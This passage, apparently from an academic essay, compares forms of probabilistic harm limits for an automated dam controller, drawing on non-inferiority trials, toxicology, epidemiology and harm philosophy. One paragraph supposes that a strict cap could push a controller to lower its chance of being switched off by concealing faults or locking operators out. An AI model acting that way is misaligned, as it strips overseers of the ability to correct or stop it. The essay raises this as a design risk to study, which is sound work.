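Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, reach a similar conclusion from a weaker premise, the constraint against doing harm. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defines this constraint as the view that, everything else being equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. Mogensen and MacAskill argue, in steps quoted in the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), that virtually anything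 a person does will indirectly cause significant harms, and that she has no more reason to expect mostly benefits than mostly harms from these indirect effects. Since the harms count for more, she should do as little as possible. They regard this conclusion as absurd, and think the most promising reply is to accept, in practice, a highly demanding duty to benefit others in the long term.

For a safety specification, this argument matters most for limits on H. Suppose the harm event covers any fatal accident anywhere over the next century. Moving a gate might slightly change when people downstream set off on journeys. That could change which of them eventually died on the roads, though probably not how many. The difference and ratio bounds would hardly be affected, since p_π and p_0 would be almost equal. But H could be large, because many of those killed would have lived under no-op. ARIA's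 2024 formula, which keeps the chance that anyone is newly harmed below one in 10,000, would then permit almost nothing except inaction. A narrow harm event with a short period avoids the problem by excluding such remote effects.

Most replies to the objection fall between banning imposed risk and ignoring it. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder rejects both extremes because an unqualified right against imposed risk would drastically restrict what people may do, but an ethics based on rights can't treat such risks as generally unobjectionable.

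One reply is to ignore very small chances. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and notes that it lets absolutist theories give enough guidance when outcomes are uncertain. Discounting requires an answer to Nozick's 1974 question, recounted in the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, of how slight a probability of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. If a controller ignores any chance of harm below one in a million, the ban becomes an absolute cap of one in a million, and small risks can add up under that cap too.

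In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2019) respond to the adding-up problem. They discuss cases where it may be permissible to act against each of two people who are probably not innocent, even though the chance that at least one is innocent exceeds the threshold. They argue that moral constraints protect individual persons, so the threshold applies to each person separately. For the valley, this suggests limiting the risk to each household instead of the chance that anyone is harmed. All the risks to one household would still have to be added together. A controller could comply with this limit by spreading a large total risk thinly over many households.

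Another approach is to ban only intended harm. Under this rule, a pilot may bomb a military target even if he foresees civilian deaths, and he can be sure of complying if he is sure of his own intentions. Huemer doubts that anyone can be that sure. He adds that if the rule protects only the innocent, it still needs a threshold for how probable a person's innocence must be before harming him is forbidden. The three limits discussed here concern outcomes, so intentions don't affect whether a controller meets them.

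*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) proposes a different understanding of risk that separates the probability of a harm from its normalcy. Normalcy depends roughly on how far events would have to depart from their usual course for the harm to happen. A rule based on normalcy might forbid opening a gate while someone is on the riverbed, but allow it when an accident would require the motor, the sensor and the siren to fail together. The rule needs no numerical threshold, but somebody has to decide what counts as normal.

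None of these replies supports a ban on every chance of harm. Such a ban is workable for harms that a design can make impossible within the model. For other harms, the designer has to set a small positive limit on their probability or leave it unlimited.

### Checking the limits by running both policies

A designer with a simulator can also check a limit by running the policy many times and counting floods. Let each run be an independent simulated year with one house picked at random. By the formula that Cloete and colleagues use for harmless runs, showing a rate below 0.001 with 95% confidence requires (1 − ε)^N = 0.05 with ε = 0.001, so:

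N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Testing against the absolute cap of 0.01 requires only 299 flood-free runs. If one run ends in a flood, the total rises to 473 under a version of the formula that allows for violations. A controller that is exactly as safe as no-op has a 97% chance of completing 299 runs without a flood, so the test rarely fails a good controller.

This method doesn't work for the ratio bound. Showing that p_π is below 0.00011 would take about 27,200 flood-free runs, even if the designer knew p_0 exactly. A controller that adds no risk would average 2.7 floods in that many runs and have only about a 7% chance of completing them without a flood.

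The designer therefore has to run both policies and compare the counts. For a standard test of the gap between two proportions, the number of runs needed for each policy is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_π(1 − p_π) + p_0(1 − p_0)] / (p_π − p_0)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance (two-sided), which means that if the two policies are equally dangerous, the test wrongly reports a gap 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance that the test detects a gap of the size in the formula. The square of their sum is about 7.85. For a controller exactly at each ceiling:

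- difference bound: n ≈ 7.85 × (0.009998 + 0.000100) / 0.01² ≈ 793
- ratio bound: n ≈ 7.85 × (0.00010999 + 0.00009999) / 0.00001² ≈ 16.5 million

With 793 runs, the designer should expect about eight floods under the controller and probably none under no-op. With 16.5 million runs, she should expect about 1,810 floods under the controller and 1,650 under no-op, a gap barely large enough to distinguish from chance. If each simulated year takes a second, 793 runs take 13 minutes per policy and 16.5 million take more than six months. A looser ratio requires far fewer runs, about 235,000 with ρ = 2.

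Running both policies on the same weather, as Kazemi and Paoletti do, can at best reduce the test for ρ = 1.1 to about 785,000 pairs of runs.

Simulating only dangerous years reduces the number of runs needed even further. Suppose floods happen only in years with an extreme storm, one year in a thousand, and that in such a year a house floods with probability 0.10 under no-op and 0.11 under the controller. The overall rates are still 0.0001 and 0.00011, but a designer who simulates only storm years needs about 14,700 runs per policy. However, these runs can't reveal a controller that floods houses in ordinary weather, for instance by opening the gates because of a faulty reading. A test at a low baseline should look for exactly this kind of new cause of harm.

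When p_0 is zero by definition, the designer doesn't need to run no-op, and 299 harmless runs are enough for the cap and the difference bound. One harmful run shows a violation of the ratio bound's ban, but no number of harmless runs can establish compliance, because (1 − ε)^N never reaches zero. A million harmless runs still leave open a probability of harm of up to about 0.000003.

### When a clinical trial has fewer events than planned

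Medical researchers have the same problem in non-inferiority trials, which check that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard one. The new treatment usually has another advantage, such as fewer side effects or a lower cost. The control group receives the standard treatment and provides the baseline. Before the trial, the researchers set a margin for how much worse the new treatment may be, expressed as a difference or a ratio. The new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for the increase in harm lies below the margin.

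White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, show that the same data can pass with a difference margin and fail with a ratio margin. They imagine an antibiotic trial whose planners expect the standard treatment to fail in 5% of patients and would accept a failure rate of up to 10% for the new one, which is a margin of five percentage points or a ratio of 2. Each group has 400 patients, and treatment fails in 20 patients in the control group and 24 in the new-treatment group. The new treatment passes on the difference, whose confidence interval runs from −2.2 to +4.2 points, but fails on the ratio, whose interval runs from 0.67 to 2.14. The data are compatible with true failure rates of 3% and 7%, which differ by less than five points but by more than a factor of two. If the treatments are equally good, a 90% chance of passing requires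 400 patients per group with the difference margin and 832 with the ratio margin.

The margins diverge further when the control group has fewer bad outcomes than planned. In *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024) examined 48 comparisons from heart trials that had used a difference margin. They converted each margin into the ratio it implied at the planned control rate, then applied that ratio to the observed rate. This changed the verdict in 11 comparisons. In ten, a treatment that had passed now failed, and none of the published conclusions had warned that this could happen. In the other, the control group had more events than planned, and a treatment that had failed now passed.

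In the CLASP IID trial, one of the ten, the planners expected a control rate of 25% and allowed 15 percentage points more, or 40%, which is 1.6 times the expected control rate. The observed control rate was 4.8%, so the same margin allowed 19.8%, about four times the observed control rate.

Another of the ten, POPular Genetics, shows how demanding a ratio can be. Patients on the new treatment had fewer events than the control group (5.1% against 5.9%), but the confidence interval extended to an increase of 0.7 points, just above the recalculated margin of 0.6. Greco and colleagues calculated that the trial would have needed 104,868 patients instead of 2,488.

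*Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020) describes the ISAR-SAFE trial, which had far fewer control events than expected. The results met the difference margin but were also consistent with a threefold increase in risk, so the investigators didn't conclude that the treatment was non-inferior.

A difference margin has the advantage of translating directly into numbers of people. Azzolina, Bressan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales*, convert it into the number needed to harm, which is one divided by the margin. That number is 100 for the reservoir's difference bound and 100,000 for the ratio bound at a baseline of 0.0001. Azzolina and colleagues warn that a difference margin alone can hide a large relative increase. With a control rate of 10%, a margin of 15 percentage points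 allows a rise to 25%.

Quartagno and colleagues' 2020 solution is to replace the single margin with a curve, called a non-inferiority frontier, which sets the highest acceptable event rate for each possible control rate. A fixed difference and a fixed ratio are both straight-line frontiers. Quartagno and colleagues believe that many investigators would consider a rise from 5% to 10% worse than a rise from 45% to 50%, although each means 50 more events per 1,000 patients. But a fixed ratio soon allows very large increases as the control rate rises. Their compromise holds this quantity constant:

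arcsin √p_π − arcsin √p_0

How precisely a trial can estimate this quantity hardly depends on the baseline, so a wrong guess about the control rate has little effect on the number of patients needed. With rates of 5% and 10%, as in the antibiotic example, the trial needs 568 patients per group.

For the reservoir, we can draw an arcsine frontier through the point where the difference and ratio bounds cross, at p_0 = 0.10. At p_0 = 0.0001, its ceiling is about 0.0007, or seven times the baseline. At p_0 = 0, the ceiling is about 0.00027, so this limit still permits a small probability of harm. The usual formula gives about 14,700 runs per policy at any baseline, though it becomes unreliable when the baseline is very close to zero.

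Researchers can also choose points on the curve by clinical judgement. Quartagno, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier*, did this with clinicians for D3, a trial of HIV treatment in children. The trial's planners had expected a failure rate of 12% in the control group and allowed the new treatment's rate to be up to ten percentage points higher. The new curve reduces that allowance to eight points at a control rate of 5% and to five points at 1%, so at 1% the new treatment's failure rate may be up to 6%. The original ratio would have allowed only about 1.8%, and the original difference would have allowed 11%.

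Researchers should choose the frontier before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick a margin that gives the answer they want. Even with a frontier chosen in advance, reading the margin off the observed control rate uses the same data twice and raises the chance of passing an inferior treatment. White and colleagues compensate with a stricter significance level whenever the margin changes. In their example, this keeps the false-pass rate below 5%, but not below the usual 2.5%. A designer who estimates p_0 and tests the controller with the same runs would need a similar correction.

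### Deciding while the difference is uncertain

A designer sometimes has to decide whether to use a controller before tests have settled whether it increases harm. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar decision at Meta, where software changes that are supposed to leave a product's main measures unaffected need approval. A common rule is to approve such a change if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. The rule is most permissive when there is least data, because a small test gives a wide interval.

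Alcain and colleagues propose judging a change by its expected loss, which is the chance that it makes things worse multiplied by how much worse it makes them on average when it does. Possible improvements count as zero, so they can't cancel possible losses. Under their policy, the company blocks a change if its expected loss exceeds an upper threshold, and reviews it if the loss falls between the upper threshold and a lower one.

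To apply this to the reservoir, let m be the estimate of p_π − p_0 and s its standard error. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve:

expected increase in harm = s·φ(m/s) + m·Φ(m/s)

φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. If m is zero, the chance that the controller increases harm is 50% whatever s is, but the expected increase is about 0.4s. With s = 0.002, that is 0.0008, or 0.8 extra flooded households a year. With s = 0.02, it is eight extra flooded households a year. A controller with a noisier test is therefore harder to approve, even if it is harmless. With a threshold of 0.001 and s = 0.0025, a controller that adds no risk fails about half the time.

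The formula can also allow some increase. For the difference bound, the designer would count only the amount by which p_π − p_0 exceeds ε. For the ratio bound, she could count only the amount by which p_π exceeds ρ·p_0.

The evidence for the method is thin. Alcain and colleagues applied it to 17 past experiments, 14 of which an expert committee had approved and three of which it had blocked. Blocking any change with an expected loss above 1% reproduced all 17 decisions, but they had chosen that threshold to fit the decisions. When they left out each experiment in turn, the method matched all 14 approvals and two of the three blocks. A simpler rule that considered only the chance of a worsening did equally well, because the experiments all had similar precision. The results don't show that considering the size of the worsening improves decisions.

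The normal approximation also fails when harm is very rare. If 100 runs of each policy produce no floods, m and s are both zero. The expected increase is then calculated as zero, and the controller passes a test that could easily have missed a serious risk. A designer can avoid this by starting with a prior distribution for p_π. If p_0 = 0 and her prior treats every value of p_π as equally likely, the expected increase after 100 harmless runs is 1/102, or about 0.0098. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about half that, because the result depends heavily on the prior when there are so few runs.

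After 10,000 harmless runs, the uniform prior gives an expected increase of about 0.0001. That is a hundredth of ε, but an increase of that size would double the flood rate in the safest valley. The designer still has to decide whether to set her threshold for expected loss as a fixed amount or as a fraction of the baseline.

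## What does each form permit when harm is likely without the system?

In the most dangerous of the three example valleys, p_0 is 0.90. If the controller leaves the gates alone, about 900 of the 1,000 households flood in a year. The example limits (δ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1.1) allow very different outcomes.

| Limit | Highest permitted p_π | Expected flooded households | Expected dry households |
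|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | 0.01 | 10 | 990 |
| Difference bound | 0.91 | 910 | 90 |
| Ratio bound | 0.99 | 990 | 10 |

The ratio bound is the loosest of the three here, though it was far stricter than the other two in the safest valley. A controller that only just meets the cap keeps 99 times as many households dry as one that only just meets the ratio bound.

### When doing nothing breaks the cap

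Doing nothing violates an absolute cap whenever p_0 exceeds δ. To comply in this valley, the controller has to prevent at least 890 of the 900 expected floods, and the gates may not be able to do that.

Suppose the best possible use of the gates would reduce the probability of flooding to 0.30. No policy then meets the cap, and the checking software can only report this. The cap gives the operators no reason to prefer 0.30 to 0.90, since both exceed 0.01. Enforcing the cap on each action separately could make things worse. For example, the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, applied to the year's flood risk with a threshold of 0.01, would reject opening the gates because a 0.30 chance of flooding would remain. The gates would stay shut, and 600 more households would flood.

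An infeasible cap still shows the authorities that no controller can make this valley safe, so the houses need flood walls or the families need to move. The dam still has to run in the meantime. Raising δ to 0.30 would let some policy comply, but the limit would then depend on the model's estimate of what the gates can achieve. If that estimate is too pessimistic, the controller can comply while preventing fewer floods than it could.

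If the gates can bring the probability below 0.01, the cap becomes a duty to rescue. One argument against this is that a safety limit should rule out certain behaviour and otherwise leave the system free to do its job. Under the cap, a controller built to store water for farms might have to keep the reservoir almost empty all year, leaving the farms without water. The cap also treats a flood the controller causes the same as one it fails to prevent, which conflicts with the constraint against doing harm. And the duty applies however much is lost in meeting it. If sending the water into a neighbouring valley is the only way to prevent the last few floods, the cap requires it, unless the harm event also covers harm to the neighbours.

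There is also a worry that such a duty gives a system reason to take more control. Suppose a house floods with probability 0.005 if the controller runs all year, but there is a 2% chance that the operators will switch it off before the storms, which puts the probability back to 0.90. Then:

p_π = 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0229

This is more than twice the cap. Without a better way of running the gates, the controller could comply only by reducing the chance of a switch-off to about 0.56%, for instance by concealing faults from the operators or locking them out. The difference bound sets a ceiling of 0.91, far above 0.0229, so the controller can comply without interfering. The cap creates no such pressure in the safest valley, where a house without the controller floods with probability 0.0001. The problem arises only when a cap is combined with a high baseline and the system can influence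 its operators. It doesn't arise for a controller that can only set gate positions, because such a controller can't lock anyone out.

The argument for the cap is that people at high risk deserve protection whatever the source of the danger. The households in this valley need help more than those in the other two, yet either relative limit lets the controller ignore them. Blaming the rain is also a weak excuse, because the reservoir holds the water that pours over the top, and whoever took charge of the gates probably took on some responsibility for the people below. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has failed at his job, even though he didn't cause the drowning. A duty to rescue is therefore easier to justify for a system that has taken over a protective role than for one that happens to be nearby. Mixed limits can remove the duty while keeping a cap for safer conditions.

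### Where the relative limits stop ruling anything out

The ratio bound's ceiling, ρ·p_0, reaches one when p_0 = 1/ρ, which is about 0.909 in the example. At or above that baseline the bound is vacuous, meaning that every policy satisfies it, even one that floods every house in the valley. Models that multiply a patient's baseline risk by a fixed factor have the same defect, since the result can exceed 100%. Huitfeldt explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) that this is partly why many statisticians distrust them.

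At 0.90 the ratio bound still rules something out, though very little. The share of the remaining chance of escape that it lets the controller destroy is:

(ρ − 1)·p_0 / (1 − p_0) = 0.1 × 0.90 / 0.10 = 0.9

This limit allows up to 90 of the 100 households that would have stayed dry to lose their homes, which is a problem whether or not it is wrong to cause a flood that was coming anyway. A looser ratio stops limiting harm at a lower baseline. With ρ = 2, the bound rules nothing out once the baseline reaches 0.50.

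The difference bound continues to constrain the controller at higher baselines, until p_0 reaches 1 − ε, or 0.99. Below that, it lets the controller eliminate a fraction ε/(1 − p_0) of the remaining chance of avoiding harm, which is a tenth at a baseline of 0.90 and half at 0.98.

Baselines can also be high outside dangerous places if the harm event covers many years or many houses. In the middle valley, if the years are independent, a house's chance of flooding at least once passes 0.909 in the 23rd year and 0.99 in the 44th. A designer who extends the harm event from one year to fifty, perhaps out of caution, therefore leaves both relative limits unable to rule anything out. Similarly, if houses in the middle valley flood independently and the harm event is that at least one of the 1,000 floods this year, p_0 is almost exactly one, and both limits permit the controller to flood all 1,000.

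### A ratio bound on escaping harm

The difference and ratio bounds both become weak at high baselines because neither depends on how much chance of escape is left. The survival-ratio bound limits the loss of that chance directly. It requires the probability of escaping harm under the policy to be at least a fixed fraction, 1 − η, of the probability under no-op:

1 − p_π ≥ (1 − η)(1 − p_0)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − p_0 − η(1 − p_0). Subtracting one from both sides and reversing the signs gives p_π ≤ p_0 + η(1 − p_0), so wherever p_0 is below one:

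(p_π − p_0) / (1 − p_0) ≤ η

The left-hand side is the added risk as a share of the chance of avoiding harm without the system. With η = 0.01, a policy may remove at most a hundredth of that chance. At p_0 = 0.90, the probability of harm may therefore rise to at most 0.901. Out of 1,000 households, 100 would have stayed dry without the system, and the limit allows one of those to flood.

| Baseline harm, p_0 | Absolute cap | Difference bound | Ratio bound | Survival-ratio bound |
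|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.11 | 10.1 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 110 | 110 | 109 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 910 | 990 | 901 |

The table gives the highest expected number of flooded households under each limit. Near p_0 = 0, the survival-ratio bound behaves like the difference bound with ε = η, so it still permits about a hundred times as many floods in the safest valley. As the baseline rises, it becomes stricter than the difference bound. For any η below one, it permits every policy only when p_0 is exactly one, meaning that every household would flood without the system. Doing nothing always satisfies the survival-ratio bound, so the bound never requires the system to rescue anyone.

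A designer can also write it as p_π − (1 − η)·p_0 ≤ η. This is another linear inequality in the two probabilities, so the software that checks difference and ratio bounds can check it too.

Testing it by simulation is harder. By the formula used for the safest valley, detecting a rise from 0.90 to the difference bound's ceiling of 0.91 takes about 13,500 runs of each policy. Detecting a rise to 0.901 takes about 1.4 million, though the designer might need as few as 7,800 pairs of runs if she runs both policies on the same weather.

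Toxicologists already use the same quantity. Some laboratory animals fall ill without exposure to the chemical being tested, and researchers have to allow for this background. *bmd*, a paper on software for these studies, defines two measures. Additional risk is the difference p − p_0, and excess risk (also called extra risk) is that difference divided by 1 − p_0. If 20% of unexposed animals fall ill, an additional risk of 10% means that 30% of exposed animals do, while an excess risk of 10% means that 28% do. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) both recommend excess risk.

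They use it to find a benchmark dose, the dose at which the response changes by a chosen amount. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) advises researchers always to report the dose for 10% extra risk, because that is close to the smallest effect most animal cancer studies can detect. Studies of people are often larger, so they allow smaller values. According to *Update of the risk assessment of inorganic arsenic in food*, an EFSA panel chose 1% extra risk for skin lesions in 2009, the same figure as η in the example. But regulators don't treat the chosen extra risk as an acceptable level of harm. *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) describes the benchmark dose as a starting point for working out an intake at which they confidently expect no appreciable harm. The practice is a precedent for the formula, but it gives little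 support to any particular η.

### Counting the harmed or the unharmed

Epidemiologists have disagreed since the 1950s about which ratio to report. Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, addressed the question in a 1958 article, *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?* She wrote that the right denominator is "the number of persons who could have been affected by the factor in question", which depends on whether the factor helps or harms. A polio vaccine can help only people who would otherwise catch polio, so researchers should compare the numbers who catch it. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have survived, so they should compare the numbers of survivors. Huitfeldt traces the formula for harmful effects to W. S. Abbott, an entomologist who in 1925 needed to measure how well insect sprays worked.

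In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) imagine a trial of Russian roulette. Some participants have to play once, the rest just wait, and the researchers count deaths from any cause over 28 days. If b is the chance of dying anyway, a player's chance of dying is b + (1 − b)/6. The game multiplies the chance of survival by 5/6 whatever b is, but the ratio and the difference between the two chances of dying both change with b. At b = 0.0001 the game makes death almost 1,700 times as likely, while at b = 0.90 it raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.917, a factor of 1.02.

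Under the example limits, a system could make everyone play this game if the baseline is at least 0.625 for the ratio bound, or at least 0.94 for the difference bound. The survival-ratio bound with η = 0.01 forbids this at every baseline below one, because playing always reduces the chance of survival by a sixth.

### When each ratio stays constant

A constant effect helps a designer who has tested a controller in one valley predict how it will perform in another. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) explains which kinds of mechanism produce a constant effect. In its model, some people are harmed by background causes whether or not they receive a treatment. Separately, some people have a "switch", a hidden trait that makes the treatment harm them.

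At the reservoir, the background cause might be a storm that floods a house whatever the gates do. The switch might be a position beside the spillway, where a house floods if the controller releases water. Let s be the share of houses in that position. If the controller never saves a house, and if a house's position has no connection with its risk from storms, a house stays dry only if it escapes both dangers:

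1 − p_π = (1 − p_0)(1 − s)

The survival ratio is then 1 − s in every valley. With s = 0.01, the controller adds about ten floods a year in the safest valley, nine in the middle one and one in the most dangerous, although its effect on the houses beside the spillway is the same in all three. It meets the survival-ratio bound in every valley, but it meets the ratio bound only in the middle and most dangerous valleys and exceeds it by a wide margin in the safest.

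If a policy only prevents harm, the ratio of harm with the policy to harm without it stays constant as the baseline risk varies. For example, if a floodgate reliably protects a share s of houses, again unrelated to their risk, p_π is p_0(1 − s). Colnet and colleagues use data on blood-pressure treatment that fit this pattern. Treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in those with a baseline of 20%, but the risk difference was 0.6 percentage points in the first group and eight in the second.

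The harm ratio could also be constant for a harmful policy, but this would require a strange mechanism in which some houses are safe from every storm as long as the controller does nothing, and lose all of that protection once it acts. Huitfeldt and colleagues compare this to a gene that prevents every allergic reaction in anyone who avoids penicillin. They suggest an evolutionary reason why such genes don't explain who reacts to the drug. Our ancestors never took penicillin, so a gene that protected them from all allergies would have spread to everybody, while a gene that caused only a penicillin allergy would have made no difference to them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a dam, so engineers have to examine the mechanism itself.

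The choice of ratio can change a decision. A study in Israel found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with a baseline risk of 1%, that ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. The survival ratio from the same study was 0.999973, which predicts a risk of about 1.0027%. The first predicted increase is about 800 times the second. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider the smaller increase more realistic, although they accept that people prone to myocarditis might also be more likely to carry the switch.

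For cases where nobody knows in advance whether a treatment helps or harms, they recommend the switch relative risk, which Mark van der Laan and colleagues proposed in 2007. It uses the harm ratio if the treatment reduces risk and the survival ratio if the treatment increases it. In a later version by Rose Baker and Dan Jackson, a single number θ runs from −1 to 1:

- if p_π > p_0, θ = (p_π − p_0)/(1 − p_0)
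- if p_π < p_0, θ = (p_π − p_0)/p_0
- if they are equal, θ = 0

The survival-ratio bound is the requirement θ ≤ η. A designer could require an improvement by making η negative. For example, θ ≤ −0.5 would make the controller halve the probability of flooding, to 0.45 in the most dangerous valley and 0.05 in the middle one.

### Objections to the survival ratio

The model rests on strong assumptions, and Huitfeldt and colleagues call their case purely theoretical. They cite convincing evidence that the harm ratio is stable for treatments that reduce risk, but leave testing the survival ratio for harmful treatments to future work.

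The assumption that the two dangers are unrelated is doubtful at a reservoir, and it matters most when the baseline is high. Suppose ten houses stand beside the spillway in the most dangerous valley. If all ten would flood in storms anyway, the controller adds no harm and the survival ratio is one. If all ten are among the 100 that would have stayed dry, the ratio is 0.90, and the controller destroys ten times the permitted share. A designer who can estimate p_π and p_0 in that valley doesn't need the ratio to be constant, but she could go badly wrong by relying on a result from another valley.

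The ratio can also change over time. In *Towards the Revival of Survival Ratio*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated it for a dose of oestrogen against placebo in a prostate cancer trial and found that it rose during follow-up. A policy might therefore fail the bound over one year but pass it over five.

Colnet and colleagues raise a different objection. They prove that, among measures that are weighted averages of subgroup effects, only the risk difference can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline both within each subgroup and across the whole population. The survival ratio for a whole valley gives most weight to the houses most likely to stay dry. Suppose that, without the system, 99 of the 100 houses on high ground would stay dry, but only one of the other 900 would. A controller that floods all 900 reduces the number of dry houses from 100 to 99. This meets the bound with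 η = 0.01, even though it removes whatever chance the low-lying houses had of staying dry. Applying the limit to each household separately would prevent this. Colnet and colleagues acknowledge that the risk difference also has a limitation, because it can be independent of the baseline only where the baseline leaves room for the effect. An increase of 0.01, for example, is impossible at a baseline above 0.99.

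The difference bound also counts every extra flood equally, whereas the survival-ratio bound allows ten extra floods in the safest valley and only one in the most dangerous. Huitfeldt and colleagues accept that someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors needs only the risk difference, if she knows it for the patients in question. For vaccines, especially scarce ones, *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* also favours the difference over Sheps's choice. A designer who prefers the survival-ratio bound must believe that people's last chance of escape deserves extra protection, a value judgement that no causal model can supply.

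Either ratio can also mislead about progress. Suppose that flood walls reduce p_0 from 0.50 to 0.10, and p_π falls from 0.55 to 0.12. The controller now seems more dangerous by the harm ratio, which rises from 1.10 to 1.20, but safer by the survival ratio, which rises from 0.90 to about 0.98. *Race and Mortality Revisited* describes this confusion in research on racial disparities in cancer. Many studies use "survival" and "mortality" interchangeably, although relative differences in survival tend to shrink as survival improves, while relative differences in mortality tend to grow.

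Both ratios depend on who counts as part of the population. Some participants in a trial of screening colonoscopy already had cancer when it began. *Choosing a sensible contrast makes "prevalence bias" irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials* compares several assumptions about how many of these cases to exclude. Across these assumptions, the risk ratio ranges from 0.48 to 0.82, while the survival ratio and the risk difference stay the same.

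At the reservoir, a designer can use this to loosen a ratio bound without changing ρ. The middle valley's limit allows ten extra floods among 1,000 houses. If she adds 1,000 abandoned houses that flood every year under any policy, the limit allows 110 extra floods, all of which could hit the original 1,000 houses. The survival-ratio bound allows nine with or without the abandoned houses, but she can loosen it by adding houses that never flood. In the most dangerous valley, adding 1,000 hilltop houses would raise the limit from one extra flood to 11. Sheps's rule about denominators excludes such houses because the controller can't affect them.

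Some epidemiologists avoid choosing between the two ratios by using the odds ratio, which compares p/(1 − p) under the two policies. Counting the unharmed instead of the harmed just gives its reciprocal. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports an argument by Suhail Doi and colleagues that the odds ratio carries over between populations with very different baselines, but the risk ratio doesn't because it has an upper limit. The odds ratio would also be attractive as a safety limit. An odds ratio of at most 1.1 allows a probability of harm of about 0.00011 in the safest valley, like the ratio bound, and about 0.908 in the most dangerous one, slightly less than the difference bound.

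Huitfeldt and colleagues reply that no switch of the kind they describe can keep the odds ratio constant between groups with different baselines, unless the treatment has no effect. The odds ratio for a whole population can also lie outside the range of the odds ratios for its parts. In an invented example from Colnet and colleagues, a treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by six both among women and among everyone else, but by 3.9 in the two groups together. The treatment would meet a limit of four in the population as a whole, even though it exceeds that limit in both groups.

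## Does a relative limit license harm that would have happened anyway?

On the morning of a storm, a side stream that joins the river below the dam is rising. One controller leaves the gates alone, and the river floods a house at noon. Another opens a gate at ten to generate electricity, and the release floods the same house at eleven. The river still rises enough to flood the house at noon, but the house is already under water.

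The controller that leaves the gates alone fails to prevent a harm, while the one that opens the gate causes the harm before the other cause can, which philosophers call pre-emption.

Neither relative limit distinguishes the two controllers. If such storms come one year in ten and nothing else floods the house, p_0 is 0.10. Both controllers have a p_π of 0.10, so the difference is zero and the ratio is one. The newly harmed share, H, is also zero because the house would have flooded under no-op, so both controllers satisfy ARIA's 2024 formula too. Both exceed the absolute cap of 0.01, which counts every flood. To meet that cap, a controller would have to avoid the release and also stop the river from flooding the house.

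Since the harm event covers a whole year, the relative limits allow a controller to cause harm much more than an hour early. It could flood a house in January that the river would have flooded in December. In the most dangerous valley, it could deliberately flood all 900 households that would have flooded under no-op and still have its full allowance for the other 100.

The licence is narrower when the harm might not have happened anyway. If the river reaches the house in nine storms out of ten, p_0 is 0.09, and a controller that opens the gate in every storm raises the probability to 0.10. The difference of 0.01 just meets the difference bound, but the ratio of 1.11 slightly exceeds the ratio bound. Both limits count only the flooding in the one storm in ten when the house would otherwise have stayed dry.

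### Pre-emption in the philosophy of harm

The relative limits share this feature with the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues use this account, and Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, calls it attractive. If the gate had stayed shut, the family's house would still have flooded, so on this account the release didn't harm them.

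In a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives a version with a military drone. Two camps stand close together, one of civilian refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone can't distinguish the camps and bombs the refugees. They would have died either way, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

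The best defence of the permissive verdict is that nobody ends up worse off. The family's kitchen is equally ruined by evening whichever water came in, and somebody has gained some electricity. A rule against the release would give up the electricity without preventing the flooding. David Boonin makes a similar argument about a parked car. A police officer is about to write a $25 ticket, but instead takes four quarters from the car and feeds the expired meter. Boonin says taking the quarters doesn't harm the owner if the officer would otherwise have written the ticket.

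That verdict is harder to accept if the officer could easily have walked away. The defence of the release is also strongest when no gate setting would have kept the house dry. If closing the gates overnight would have lowered the river enough to save the house, "it would have flooded anyway" is true only because the comparison is with doing nothing. The defence also works only if the lost hour doesn't matter. The family could have used that hour to carry furniture upstairs or to leave, and in a fast flood someone might die without it. Defining the harm event as "someone drowns" rather than "the house floods" would capture that added risk.

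Other defenders of the comparative account try to avoid the counterintuitive verdicts. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Justin Klocksiem argues that the relevant alternative depends on context. Someone who breaks your legs harms you if the salient alternative is that everyone leaves you alone, but not if the salient alternative is that a killer finds you uninjured. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* also gives priority to relevant alternatives, which depend on the practical question a situation raises. A designer has to fix the alternative before the storm, so for her either proposal means choosing a different baseline.

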